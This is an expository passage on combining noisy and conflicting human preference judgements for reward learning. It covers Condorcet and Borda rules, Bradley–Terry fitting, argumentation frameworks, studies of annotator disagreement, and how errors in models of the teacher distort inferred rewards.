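| A, C, B | 11 | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| B, A, C | 14 | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| C, B, A | 15 | Under 0.1% | 1% |

The rule ranks A first, B second and C third, overruling the five votes for C over A. Young (1994) explains in *Optimal Group Decisions* that, in a cycle of three, the rule overrules the smallest majority.

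The probabilities in the table come from the simplest error model. Suppose that a true ranking exists, that all six rankings were equally likely at the start, and that each comparison comes out the wrong way round with probability e, independently of the rest. If a ranking contradicts k of the 20 judgements, the probability of the data under that ranking is

e^k × (1 − e)^(20 − k)

Each further contradiction multiplies this probability by e / (1 − e), which is less than 1 whenever the flip rate e is below one half. The ranking with the fewest contradictions is therefore the most probable one at any such flip rate.

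Condorcet reasoned this way in 1785, though he seems to have got confused when there were more than three options. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits him with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. So the two families of methods can agree exactly. An engineer who keeps the ranking with the fewest contradictions, without assigning probabilities to errors, gets the same ranking as one who assumes a uniform flip rate. The second also learns how likely the ranking is to be right, which is 80% at a flip rate of 20% but only 50% at 40%.

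The two may also want different things from the ranking. Young distinguishes people who see voting as a search for the correct answer from people who see it as a fair compromise between different values, and argues that both should use this rule under suitable conditions. A learner could therefore adopt the rule without deciding whether the five votes for C over A were mistakes.

The agreement ends when some comparisons are easier than others. Suppose teachers are wrong one time in ten when they compare A with C, and three times in ten on the other two pairs. Contradicting a vote then makes a ranking 9 times less probable if the vote is on A and C, but only 2.3 times less probable if it is on another pair. The most probable ranking becomes C, A, B, which contradicts six of the less reliable votes and agrees with the five more reliable ones. The learner can correct the rule by weighting each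 vote by ln((1 − e) / e), where e is the vote's error rate, but it then needs to know the error rates. The same formula applies to teachers of differing ability. In Young's example of a committee setting interest rates, a member who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time.

### How this differs from fitting scores

A Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences between hidden scores into probabilities, ranks A first, C second and B third when fitted to the same 20 judgements. It gives B only a 48% chance of beating C, although B won all six comparisons between them. B's nine losses to A lower its score, and the model uses that same score to compare B with C.

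According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores when it has unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model. The French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed these scores in 1770. When every voter ranks every candidate, a candidate's score is the number of times voters placed it above another candidate.

Condorcet attacked Borda's method with an election of 81 voters. Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Borda's method puts Paul first, with a score of 109 to Peter's 101. Condorcet thought this absurd, because Peter beats both of his rivals and the votes about Jack have no bearing on whether Peter is better than Paul. The ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes is Peter, Paul, Jack, which contradicts 73, while the same ranking with Paul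 ahead of Peter contradicts 74.

Young notes that Borda's method sometimes gives a sharper estimate of which option is best, even if errors follow a uniform flip rate. If the 81 voters are right only 51% of the time, the most probable single ranking still starts with Peter, but Paul is more likely to be the best candidate when we add up the probabilities of all the rankings that start with each of them. Borda's method might therefore suit a learner that needs only one good response and whose teachers are barely better than chance.

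The fewest-contradictions rule is also slow to compute. Ten responses have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* proves that one approximation, an older voting rule called Tideman's rule, finds a winner within a factor of two of the optimum.

Engineers have recently applied the rule to language models' comparisons, which are also inconsistent. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) adds up the preferences of several models, then breaks every cycle by removing judgements with the smallest possible total weight. *RRC* (2026) uses the rule to turn one model's inconsistent comparisons into a ranking and trains another model on that ranking.

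*Voting with the Graph* (2025) gives a reason to trust such clean-ups. If a correct ranking exists, a false judgement tends to conflict with many true ones, so judgements that appear in many cycles are more likely to be wrong. This argument suits a single model that makes occasional mistakes, but it works poorly when the cycle comes from people who are each consistent but want different things.

### Margins and slack

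Margin-based ranking, which takes less computation, gives each response a score and requires the winner of every comparison to beat the loser by at least one point. When a comparison can't meet this requirement, its slack is the number of points by which it falls short. The learner chooses scores that minimize the total slack, usually with a small added penalty for extreme scores. The budget method from decision analysis capped this total in advance, whereas margin-based ranking penalizes each point of slack.

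For the 20 judgements, the best scores put A one point above B and B one point above C. Fifteen judgements need no slack. The other five require C to be one point above A, but C is two points below, so each needs three points of slack, for a total of 15. Scoring all three responses equally would give a total of 20. The method gives the same result here as the fewest-contradictions rule.

It can disagree because it measures the size of each contradiction as well as counting them. Suppose the reward model can use only the length of an answer. Three teachers each prefer an answer that is ten words longer than its rival, and a fourth prefers one that is 100 words shorter. If every ten extra words add a point, the first three judgements hold and the fourth misses by 11 points. If every ten extra words subtract a tenth of a point, the fourth judgement holds and the other three miss by 1.1 points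 each, or 3.3 altogether. Because 3.3 is less than 11, the learner favours shorter answers, which contradicts three of the four judgements.

Bradley–Terry training reaches the same conclusion from these four judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), drawing on a proof by Ge and co-workers, describes a weakness of the large class of methods that includes both. When rewards are a weighted sum of features, these methods can fail to reproduce the ranking that majorities support, even if the reward model can represent it. They can also rank a response below one that every teacher considered worse.

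The fewest-contradictions rule fixes only the first of these faults. Ge and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a version of the rule for such reward models always returns the majority ranking when it can, but may still go against a unanimous preference. The rule is also much harder to compute. Slack terms are popular partly because the total slack has no misleading local minima in these models, so a computer can find the best scores quickly.

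### Arguments that attack and defend one another

None of these rules can represent the third annotator's point about the abolished deadline, since she did not compare the two answers. An argumentation framework can. In its basic form, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced, it is a set of arguments together with a record of which arguments attack which. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the standard definitions:

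- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that stops being admissible however one enlarges it.

S is the case for the short answer, L is the case for the long answer, and D is the point about the deadline. S and L attack each other because they can't both be right. Without D, there are two preferred extensions, one containing only S and one containing only L, so the framework leaves the conflict open. D attacks L and nothing attacks D, so once D is added, the only preferred extension contains S and D. If someone later shows that the deadline still applies to the self-employed, that new argument attacks D, and L becomes acceptable again.

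Preferences over arguments can settle a conflict between two arguments that attack each other. In a common version, an attack fails if the attacked argument ranks above its attacker. Suppose the annotator who chose the long answer read both answers carefully and the other annotator only glanced at them. If careful readings rank higher, the attack from S on L fails and L defeats S. D would still defeat L, unless L also ranks above D.

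The basic framework ignores how many judgements support each attack, so it can accept nothing when the attacks form a cycle. Suppose A, B and C are three responses, and each attacks the one it beats in the 20 judgements. A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A. No response can defend itself, so the only preferred extension is the empty set. The fewest-contradictions rule, by contrast, uses the counts of nine, six and five to pick a ranking. Accepting nothing is reasonable if the learner can ask the teachers for more information, but it gives a reward model nothing to train on.

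### Argumentative reward learning

*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022), presented as a poster at the ICML Workshop on Human-Machine Collaboration and Teaming, combined this machinery with learning from human comparisons. An invented example with four trajectories through a maze shows how such a method can work. P and Q reach the exit, while R and S finish in a dead end.

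1. The learner produces the four trajectories and treats each one as an argument.
2. It puts similar trajectories in the same group, here P with Q and R with S. Trajectories from different groups attack each other, which makes four conflicting pairs and eight attacks.
3. A teacher compares three of the pairs. She prefers P to R and Q to S, but she also picks S over P.
4. The learner extends her judgements to the groups. Two of them favour the group that reached the exit and one favours the other group, so the exit group wins by two to one.
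5. The attacks by R and S on P and Q now fail, because they come from the lower-ranked group. P and Q form the only preferred extension.
6. The learner fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the four comparisons that follow, which are P over R, P over S, Q over R and Q over S. It can then use the reward model to train the policy.

The teacher made three judgements, but the reward model received four. One of the four, Q over R, concerns a pair she never saw. Another, P over S, is the opposite of what she said.

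Ward and colleagues say that several experiments show that generalising people's preferences reduces the burden on the user. The benefit is probably greatest when judgements are scarce. Generalising adds no human input beyond the original judgements, only the assumption that similar trajectories deserve similar treatment. A reward model can learn that regularity by itself from enough examples. The rule then adds little, and it may do harm by hiding real differences between members of the same group.

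### Whether the method makes learning more robust

*Argumentative Reward Learning* says in its abstract that its method makes the reward model more robust. But learning well from a few correct judgements is different from coping with mistaken ones, and a rule that extends judgements to similar cases also extends the mistakes.

Suppose two groups contain 20 trajectories each, so the learner has 400 comparisons to fill in between them. If teachers have judged five of those pairs and each judgement has a 20% chance of being a slip, the majority favours the right group 94% of the time, and in those cases all 400 comparisons come out right. But if teachers have judged only one pair and that judgement was a slip, all 400 come out wrong. The rule is most attractive when judgements are scarce, but that is also when a single slip can affect the most comparisons.

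Step 4 settles the conflict by counting votes, not by weighing arguments. With two groups, choosing the side with more votes is the same as applying the fewest-contradictions rule, so it gives the most probable answer under a uniform flip rate. The teacher's choice of S over P lost by two votes to one. She may have had a good reason for it, such as P reaching the exit by crossing a hazard. In a full argumentation framework, that reason could attack the case for P and overturn the result. Here the learner receives only comparisons, so the framework doesn't include her reason.

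The last step creates another weakness. A Bradley–Terry model treats each comparison as separate evidence, so it counts 400 comparisons derived from one judgement as 400 agreeing choices. The reward model can become very confident from a single click. Giving each derived comparison a weight of 1/400 would remove this false certainty but not the mistaken preference.

### Other work on arguments and feedback

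Researchers had given arguments to learning systems before. Of the methods covered in the survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024), the closest to the tax example is that of Možina and co-workers (2007). Experts attached reasons to training examples, such as "this case belongs to class C because of these features", and an algorithm had to learn rules consistent with those reasons. In 2012, Gao and co-workers collected experts' arguments about tactics in simulated robot football. Their learner received extra reward for actions supported by the accepted arguments, and it learned significantly better policies.

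These experts explained themselves at length, which most annotators have no time to do. Rago and colleagues observe that the benefits of such work typically depend on having experts who can add rules or preferences. They also criticise the field for having few working implementations and few user studies. Of the 25 works their tables list on improving or explaining machine learning with arguments, only four involve reinforcement learning, and all four rely on simulations. Argumentative reward learning isn't among them.

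There has been little direct follow-up since. *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on 60,000 randomly generated frameworks to work out which arguments stand. It used human feedback only to make the models' explanations easier to follow, and the models didn't use arguments to resolve conflicts in that feedback.

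Civit and colleagues come closer to the problem of conflicting teachers. In their case study, an assistive robot has to choose between the preferences of a caregiver and a care recipient during a test of physical frailty. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, and its attackers and supporters then lower or raise that score. If E is the total strength of the supporters minus that of the attackers, an argument with base score b ends up with a strength of

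b − b × E² / (1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

Suppose the care recipient wants a break, and this argument has a base score of 0.6. The caregiver's reply that the test is nearly over, with a strength of 0.5, lowers the score to 0.48. If the robot then notices that the care recipient is unsteady on their feet, a supporting argument with a strength of 0.8, the score rises to 0.63. The robot can change its decision immediately, without retraining, and show both people which arguments led to it.

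The outcome depends on the base scores, as the researchers' sensitivity analysis confirms. A base score of 0.4 for the same wish would have produced a final strength of only 0.45. Choosing base scores therefore poses the same difficulty as choosing a flip rate or a loss threshold. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) is about deriving these scores from what users say they prefer. Engineers would then not have to pick the numbers by hand, but users can be as inconsistent about the importance of an argument as they are about the responses.

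## Whether an error can be told from a real difference of view

Overruling the single vote for B requires some reason to think the teacher didn't mean it. Error models and filters discount some judgements as mistakes, so they depend on such reasons existing. The preference game avoids the problem by counting every judgement, but that makes sense only if people mean most of what they choose. The two approaches therefore differ on whether a learner can recognise errors in the data it usually has.

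### One behaviour, opposite goals

Suppose a woman loses a chess game to her young nephew. Her moves are the same whether she tried to win and played badly or deliberately let him win.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that this problem is general. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward, just as the teacher's answers alone can't show whether she is right or wrong four times in five.

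A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. Here are three absurd explanations of the chess game:

- The woman is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to make the moves she makes.
- She always does the opposite of what would serve her goals, and she wants to avoid making those moves.
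- She wants nothing and makes those moves by habit.

Each program consists of a description of how she plays plus a line or two. No explanation can be much shorter, because any program that explains her play must contain enough information to reproduce it. The true explanation might be that she likes winning, is fond of her nephew and gets careless in endgames. That explanation contains more information than a description of her play, so its program is probably longer. A preference for short programs may therefore favour one of the absurd explanations.

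This means that a learner needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and can't get that assumption from behaviour. It doesn't rule out knowing what another person wants.

### What a modest assumption can do

The usual assumption that teachers are right more often than not rules out a teacher who is wrong four times in five. But it only concerns average accuracy, so it doesn't identify which judgements are wrong. An annotator who is right in 80% of her comparisons could be wrong in every comparison about tax, if tax makes up a fifth of her work. Her comparisons would look the same as those of an annotator who makes no mistakes but wants something unusual from tax answers. To tell them apart, the learner would have to assume that people are right more often than not on every kind of question, which is false of an annotator who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

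Another reply is to watch people when their goal is known. If someone is trying to win a game with a fixed score, any departure from the best play is a mistake, and a learner can study those mistakes and look for the same pattern elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested this with simulated people who moved around small grid worlds and had biases such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. The researchers trained a neural network on tasks with known rewards to model how these people planned, then used it to infer the rewards in new tasks. In another version, the learner knew no rewards but assumed the person was close to rational.

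Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. Better networks might reduce this problem, but the method would still depend on people making the same mistakes when they pursue their own goals as when they pursue assigned ones. This is a difficulty for annotation, because an annotator's mistakes about capital cities are little guide to how she judges tone.

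### A minority that looks like noise

When the comparisons come from many annotators, even a correct assumption about competence may not be enough to tell errors from differences of view. Suppose three tax answers differ only in length, and 60% of annotators prefer shorter answers while 40% have the reverse preference. Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 2 between the short and medium answers and between the medium and long ones. Annotators who prefer shorter answers choose the short one over the medium one 88% of the time, and those who prefer longer answers do so 12% of the time. Across all annotators, the short answer is chosen over the medium one 58% of the time.

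In another population, 20% of annotators like short answers and the other 80% choose at random. The average is again 58%, and the two populations also match on the other pairs. They differ only when each annotator picks the best of all three answers.

| Choice | 40% have the opposite taste | 80% choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 58% | 58% |
| Medium over long | 58% | 58% |
| Short over long | 60% | 60% |
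| Short as best of three | 53% | 44% |
| Medium as best of three | 12% | 29% |
| Long as best of three | 36% | 27% |

Both groups in the first population tend to avoid the medium answer, whereas people who choose at random pick it a third of the time.

A third population would give the same pairwise results if everyone in it liked short answers but 40% of the recorded comparisons were flipped. A learner that corrects for a 40% flip rate would therefore treat the settled preference of a large minority as noise. NUTMEG, which estimates a separate label for each group, avoids this mistake only because researchers supply each annotator's group.

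*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves the general result that if each annotator makes only one pairwise comparison, the data can't reveal the distribution of tastes, however many annotators there are. The proof uses two equally large groups with opposite tastes. Every pair then splits 50:50, however strongly people feel, so the data look the same as if everyone were indifferent. The paper also restates a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and co-workers, which shows that if each person instead chooses the best of three or more options, even just once, the choices of enough people reveal the full distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that these features vary enough, and that which options people see doesn't depend on their tastes.

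Other models of choice have similar limits. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that people's scores for an item follow a bell curve and that scores for different items can be correlated. They prove that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise data, but that best-of-three choices determine the pattern. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably estimate how much users' preferences vary.

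A learner can also identify tastes from pairwise comparisons if each annotator makes enough of them. But Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model, which would make the method impractical for a large model.

They also tested best-of-three choices on simulated users, who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Models trained on choices between pairs ranked test items correctly 52% and 55% of the time for the two opposite personalities. With best-of-three choices, both figures rose to 58%, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65% to 63%. The extra option helped where the theory predicted, but accuracy remained below the 71% to 77% reached by models trained with the personalities known.

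The theorem also depends on the right model of how people choose among three options. Shoppers often pick a middle option as a compromise. If annotators did the same, they would choose the medium answer more often, and a population with two opposite tastes would look more like one that chooses at random.

### How much real disagreement is error

Pairwise labels can't show whether a disagreement comes from error or a real difference of view, so researchers have looked at what annotators disagreed about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets of comparisons between chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated every response from 1 to 5. The study counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference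 was more than slight. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

These rates don't show that the annotators really held different views. If four annotators have the same view of every pair but each independently mislabels just under 12% of them, their labels will still differ on 39% of pairs.

The strength of the preferences is better evidence. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Near-ties are unlikely to explain many of these. Disagreement was also partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each response, and these models distinguished pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on better than standard models did. If slips were equally likely on every pair, the text would not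 help predict which pairs annotators would disagree on.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more pairs from each. The table gives the main categories, and a pair could fall into several.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
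| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste, and that factors such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) summarises this by saying that fewer than 25% of the cases were pure annotation error.

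That figure doesn't measure how often annotators make mistakes, because the "mistakes" category in the original study covers false statements and other faults in the chatbot's responses. Some of the resulting disagreements are annotator errors, such as when one person misses a false date, and others are differences of view about how much the date matters. The length category may also include annotator errors. If an annotator skims both answers and picks the longer one, a researcher who sees only the responses and the labels will probably record a disagreement about length. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

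Xu and colleagues use the term human label variation, introduced by Plank in 2022, for legitimate disagreement between annotators. They call a label an error if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction. The distinction is sensible, but a reader can't tell from the label alone whether it was an error, because one annotator can give a label for a valid reason and another can give the same label for an invalid one.

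Researchers often use the type of task to distinguish error from a real difference of view. They treat disagreement about whether a picture shows a cat as error and disagreement about humour as taste. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that this can become circular. People infer from annotators' disagreement that a task is subjective, then excuse the disagreement because the task is subjective.

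### Cycles in individuals and groups

Preference cycles might seem a clearer sign of error, at least within one person. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can't show how common cycles are, because each prompt has only two responses and a cycle needs three. The best evidence comes from psychology and elections.

In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. X was the most intelligent, Y the best looking and Z the richest. Each also came second on one of the other qualities and last on the third. Seventeen students (27%) preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Anyone who always picks the partner who is better on two of the three qualities will produce this cycle without making a mistake.

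Random slips around fixed rankings are a poor explanation of May's cycles. If every answer had the same independent chance of being a slip, we would expect at most 4 in 27 students (15%) to show that particular cycle, whatever the slip rate. But students whose rankings changed from one question to the next could produce about as many cycles as May found. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined more than 20 studies of cyclic choice, including a famous one by Amos Tversky, and also found that much of the data fits people whose rankings vary but never contain a cycle.

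May's students also formed a cycle as a group. They preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. This cycle depended on the 17 students who had cycles of their own. Without them, the group would have preferred Y to X by 23 to 22, and the cycle would have disappeared.

Elections provide a cleaner measure for groups, because voters who rank the candidates can't contradict themselves. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, collected studies of 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of them (9.4%). The true rate may be lower, since researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle. These elections are weak evidence of how often chatbot users would form cycles.

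### Labels that contradict the reward most of the time

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report an unusually high rate of apparent error in two datasets of human comparisons between clips of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The task has a built-in reward, so they could check which clip in each pair earned more reward. The human labels contradicted it 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other.

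The researchers call this noise, but independent random flips at a rate below one half can't explain it. If people preferred the clip with more reward and sometimes slipped, they would on average agree with the reward more than half the time. If there were few labels, chance could account for a disagreement rate slightly above 50%. With 100 labels and a true rate of 50%, disagreement of 55% or more would occur about one time in five, but 60% or more only about one time in 35. Otherwise, something must have biased the labels against the reward. People may have misread the clips in the same way, the labels may have been recorded wrongly, or people may have judged something other than the reward.

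The trained policies are weak evidence that the pen labels contain useful information missed by the comparison with the reward. Policies that Yang and colleagues trained on these labels scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two tasks, while one rival method scored 4.5 and 14.4. When they flipped labels at random in a different task, every method they tested got worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50%. However, training on the pen tasks also made the policies imitate recorded movements, which may explain much of their performance. A simple test would be to retrain with every label reversed, which should improve the policy if the labels really are mostly backwards.

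Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suggest what people might be judging instead in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. The usual error model assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best the learner could have done from where it started. When actions have predictable results, it is

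regret = best total available at the start − (reward collected + best total still available at the end)

Suppose one clip begins with the pen almost in position, so the hand could earn 20 points. It collects 8 and then lets the pen slip, leaving at most 5 more. The clip's regret is 20 − (8 + 5) = 7. Another clip begins with the pen badly placed, so the hand could earn only 12. It collects 3 and moves the pen well, leaving 9 still available. This clip's regret is 12 − (3 + 9) = 0. The first clip has more reward, but anyone judging the hand's skill would prefer the second, and a check against total reward would count that choice as an error.

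Knox and colleagues taught people the scoring rules of a driving game on a grid, then asked them to compare short clips. Regret predicted their choices better than total reward did, and rewards learned with the regret model led to better driving. These people knew the goal, so the usual model's poorer fit came at least partly from its wrong assumption that they were comparing total reward. The same explanation might apply to the pen labels. Researchers could test it by estimating the regret of each clip and recounting the labels that look wrong.

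### What to ask annotators

Better questions could resolve some of this uncertainty. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what a learner can discover from different kinds of feedback. Anonymous comparisons in which annotators must pick a side reveal only the overall split. If the same annotators answer twice, the learner can also measure lasting disagreement between people. A "no preference" button reveals how often people have no view.

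The table shows four situations in which 80% of answers favour A. In each of them, two different annotators disagree 32% of the time.

| Cause of the 80:20 split | How often an annotator contradicts herself when forced to choose | How often "no preference" is chosen if offered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but slips 20% of the time | 32% | 0% |
| 80% always prefer A and 20% always prefer B | 0% | 0% |
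| Everyone prefers A but sees no difference on 40% of occasions | 32% | 40% |
| 60% always prefer A and 40% never have a preference | 20% | 40% |

The learner needs both repeats and the button, because repeats can't distinguish the first situation from the third, and the button can't distinguish the third from the fourth. Using repeats assumes that annotators answer afresh the second time, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues advise leaving a gap between repeats.

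Saravanan and colleagues tested the idea only on artificial data, with 512 ordinary labels for each question plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the button. MultiPref, by comparison, has four labels per question. With so few labels, a real project would have to pool similar questions and decide which ones count as similar.

Asking annotators again can show that a disagreement lasts, but not that both sides are right. In the second situation, the 20% who always prefer B may have a different taste or share a false belief, and the learner needs their reasons to tell which. Gruber and colleagues describe a study by Weber-Genzel and co-workers (2024) that collected annotators' labels and explanations, then a second round of judgements on whether each label and explanation was valid. Someone can check the claim "B names the right capital", but preferring B because it is shorter is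 not a mistake if the annotator wants a short answer. People can also invent a reason after a careless choice, so an explanation is better evidence when the annotator gives it again later.

All of this takes time, so Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a small part of the data and ordinary comparisons on the rest. On that small part, a project could also show three responses instead of two, include the "no preference" button, and ask for a one-sentence reason whenever an annotator disagrees with the majority or with her own earlier answer. It should also ask for reasons on some unanimous answers, since the annotators may all have made the same mistake.

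## What a wrong error model costs, compared with none

A project's staff could learn how its teachers err by repeating questions and offering a "no preference" button, but most preference datasets were collected without these measures. Anyone training on such data has to choose between an error model that is probably wrong and no error model.

Using "no error model" usually means making no allowance for errors beyond those that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, because ordinary DPO and ordinary reward models already contain that model. An engineer who leaves out the rationality coefficient has in effect set it to 1.

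A loss designed without probabilities can be almost the same as one designed with them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of each for graded comparisons. On a scale with three answers, "A is better", "about equal" and "B is better", both methods place two thresholds on the gap between A's and B's scores, say at −1 and 1. The probabilistic method gives "about equal" a probability of S(1 − gap) − S(−1 − gap), where S(x) is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^−x), and takes −ln of this probability as the loss. The other method has no model of the annotator and adds a penalty for each threshold, which gives a loss of −ln S(1 − gap) − ln S(gap + 1).

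With these thresholds, the two losses for an "about equal" answer differ by 0.145 at every gap. They are 0.77 and 0.63 at a gap of 0, and 1.51 and 1.36 at a gap of 2. Because the difference is constant, the answer has the same effect on the scores under both methods. For the other two answers, the second method adds one more penalty. The two methods can still train nearly the same reward model, even though the two camps disagree about the theory.

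### Small mistakes about the teacher

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong and co-workers proved that a model only slightly wrong about the teacher's behavior can lead a learner to infer a reward arbitrarily far from the true one. They also found conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the teacher. These conditions concern how sharply the likelihood of the teacher's choices changes as the reward changes.

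Under the Bradley–Terry model, the effect of a one-percentage-point error in choice probability depends on how certain the choice is. If A and B are equally good but people choose A 51% of the time, the learner infers a reward gap of 0.04 instead of 0, which hardly matters. If A is better by 20 units but people misclick 1% of the time, the learner sees 99% agreement and infers a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, which is more than 15 units too small. The curve of choice probability against reward gap is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, where a tiny change in behaviour corresponds to a large change in inferred reward. If every choice probability in the data is between, say, 10% and 90%, the error in inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model.

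A gap of 4.6 instead of 20 still puts A first, but the underestimate causes mistakes when the learner combines what it inferred from different comparisons. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points and a tidy layout 6. Annotators choose the tidier layout 99.75% of the time, and the learner correctly infers 6. When they compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, they skim and choose the incorrect one 1% of the time, so the learner infers 4.6 for correctness. It will then prefer a tidy incorrect answer to an untidy correct one.

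A crude error model that assumes a 1% flip rate everywhere doesn't fix this. It can attribute the mistakes on accuracy to flips, which raises the inferred value of a correct answer. But it can't produce agreement above 99%, so the 99.75% agreement on layout pushes the inferred value of layout up without limit. Comparisons that set accuracy directly against layout would help more than either version of the formula.

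Chan, Critch and Dragan studied larger and more systematic departures from perfect choice in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021). They found that a person with a systematic bias can reveal more about her preferences than a perfectly rational person, provided the learner models the bias correctly. For example, a walker can stop at a nearby prize of unknown value, at most 2.5 points, or go on to a prize worth 10 that is three steps further away. A perfect planner always goes on, so the learner can infer nothing about the nearby prize from her choice. A short-sighted walker who halves the value of a prize for each extra step treats the distant one as worth 1.25. She stops only if the nearby prize is worth more than that, so a learner that knows her bias can tell from her choice whether its value is above or below 1.25.

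A learner that assumes the short-sighted walker plans perfectly will conclude, when she stops, that the nearby prize is worth more than 10. Chan and co-workers found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can mislead the learner so much that it would do better to ignore her behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. This is the strongest argument for having no model, but it applies to strong biases, not occasional misclicks.

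### Guessing too high and guessing too low

The rationality coefficient is the crudest error model in common use because it represents every kind of human error with one number. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when that number is wrong. Their learner had to infer how much a person valued cells of different colours in a small grid world, choosing from 1,000 candidate rewards. People could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop a robot partway along its route.

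The researchers first measured the person's reliability. They assigned the person four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the reliability coefficient that made this feedback most probable. The learner then got five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward. The researchers compared the fitted coefficient with the usual default of 1 and, for simulated people, with the true value.

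When the simulated people were much noisier than the default assumed, the default led to far worse policies, while the fitted coefficient did about as well as the true one. Guessing the coefficient too low did much less harm than guessing it too high, because the coefficient multiplies the reward gap between the two options. A learner that overrates its teacher can therefore rule out the true reward after one wrong answer. Suppose the teacher slips once on a pair with a true gap of 4. With a coefficient of 0.5, that slip had a 12% chance under the true reward, so it cuts the true reward's probability by a factor of about 8. With a coefficient of 1 the factor is about 56, and with 2 it is about 3,000.

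Ghosal and colleagues also argue that guessing a low coefficient is safe with a perfect teacher, because the true reward is at least as likely an explanation as any other, whatever the coefficient. Their proof leaves out part of the formula, and the claim isn't true in general. If a perfect teacher picks A, and the reward gap is 1 under the true reward but 3 under a rival candidate, a coefficient of 1 gives her choice a probability of 73% under the truth and 95% under the rival. Lowering the coefficient to 0.1 narrows this to 52% and 57%, so a low guess just keeps the learner undecided for longer.

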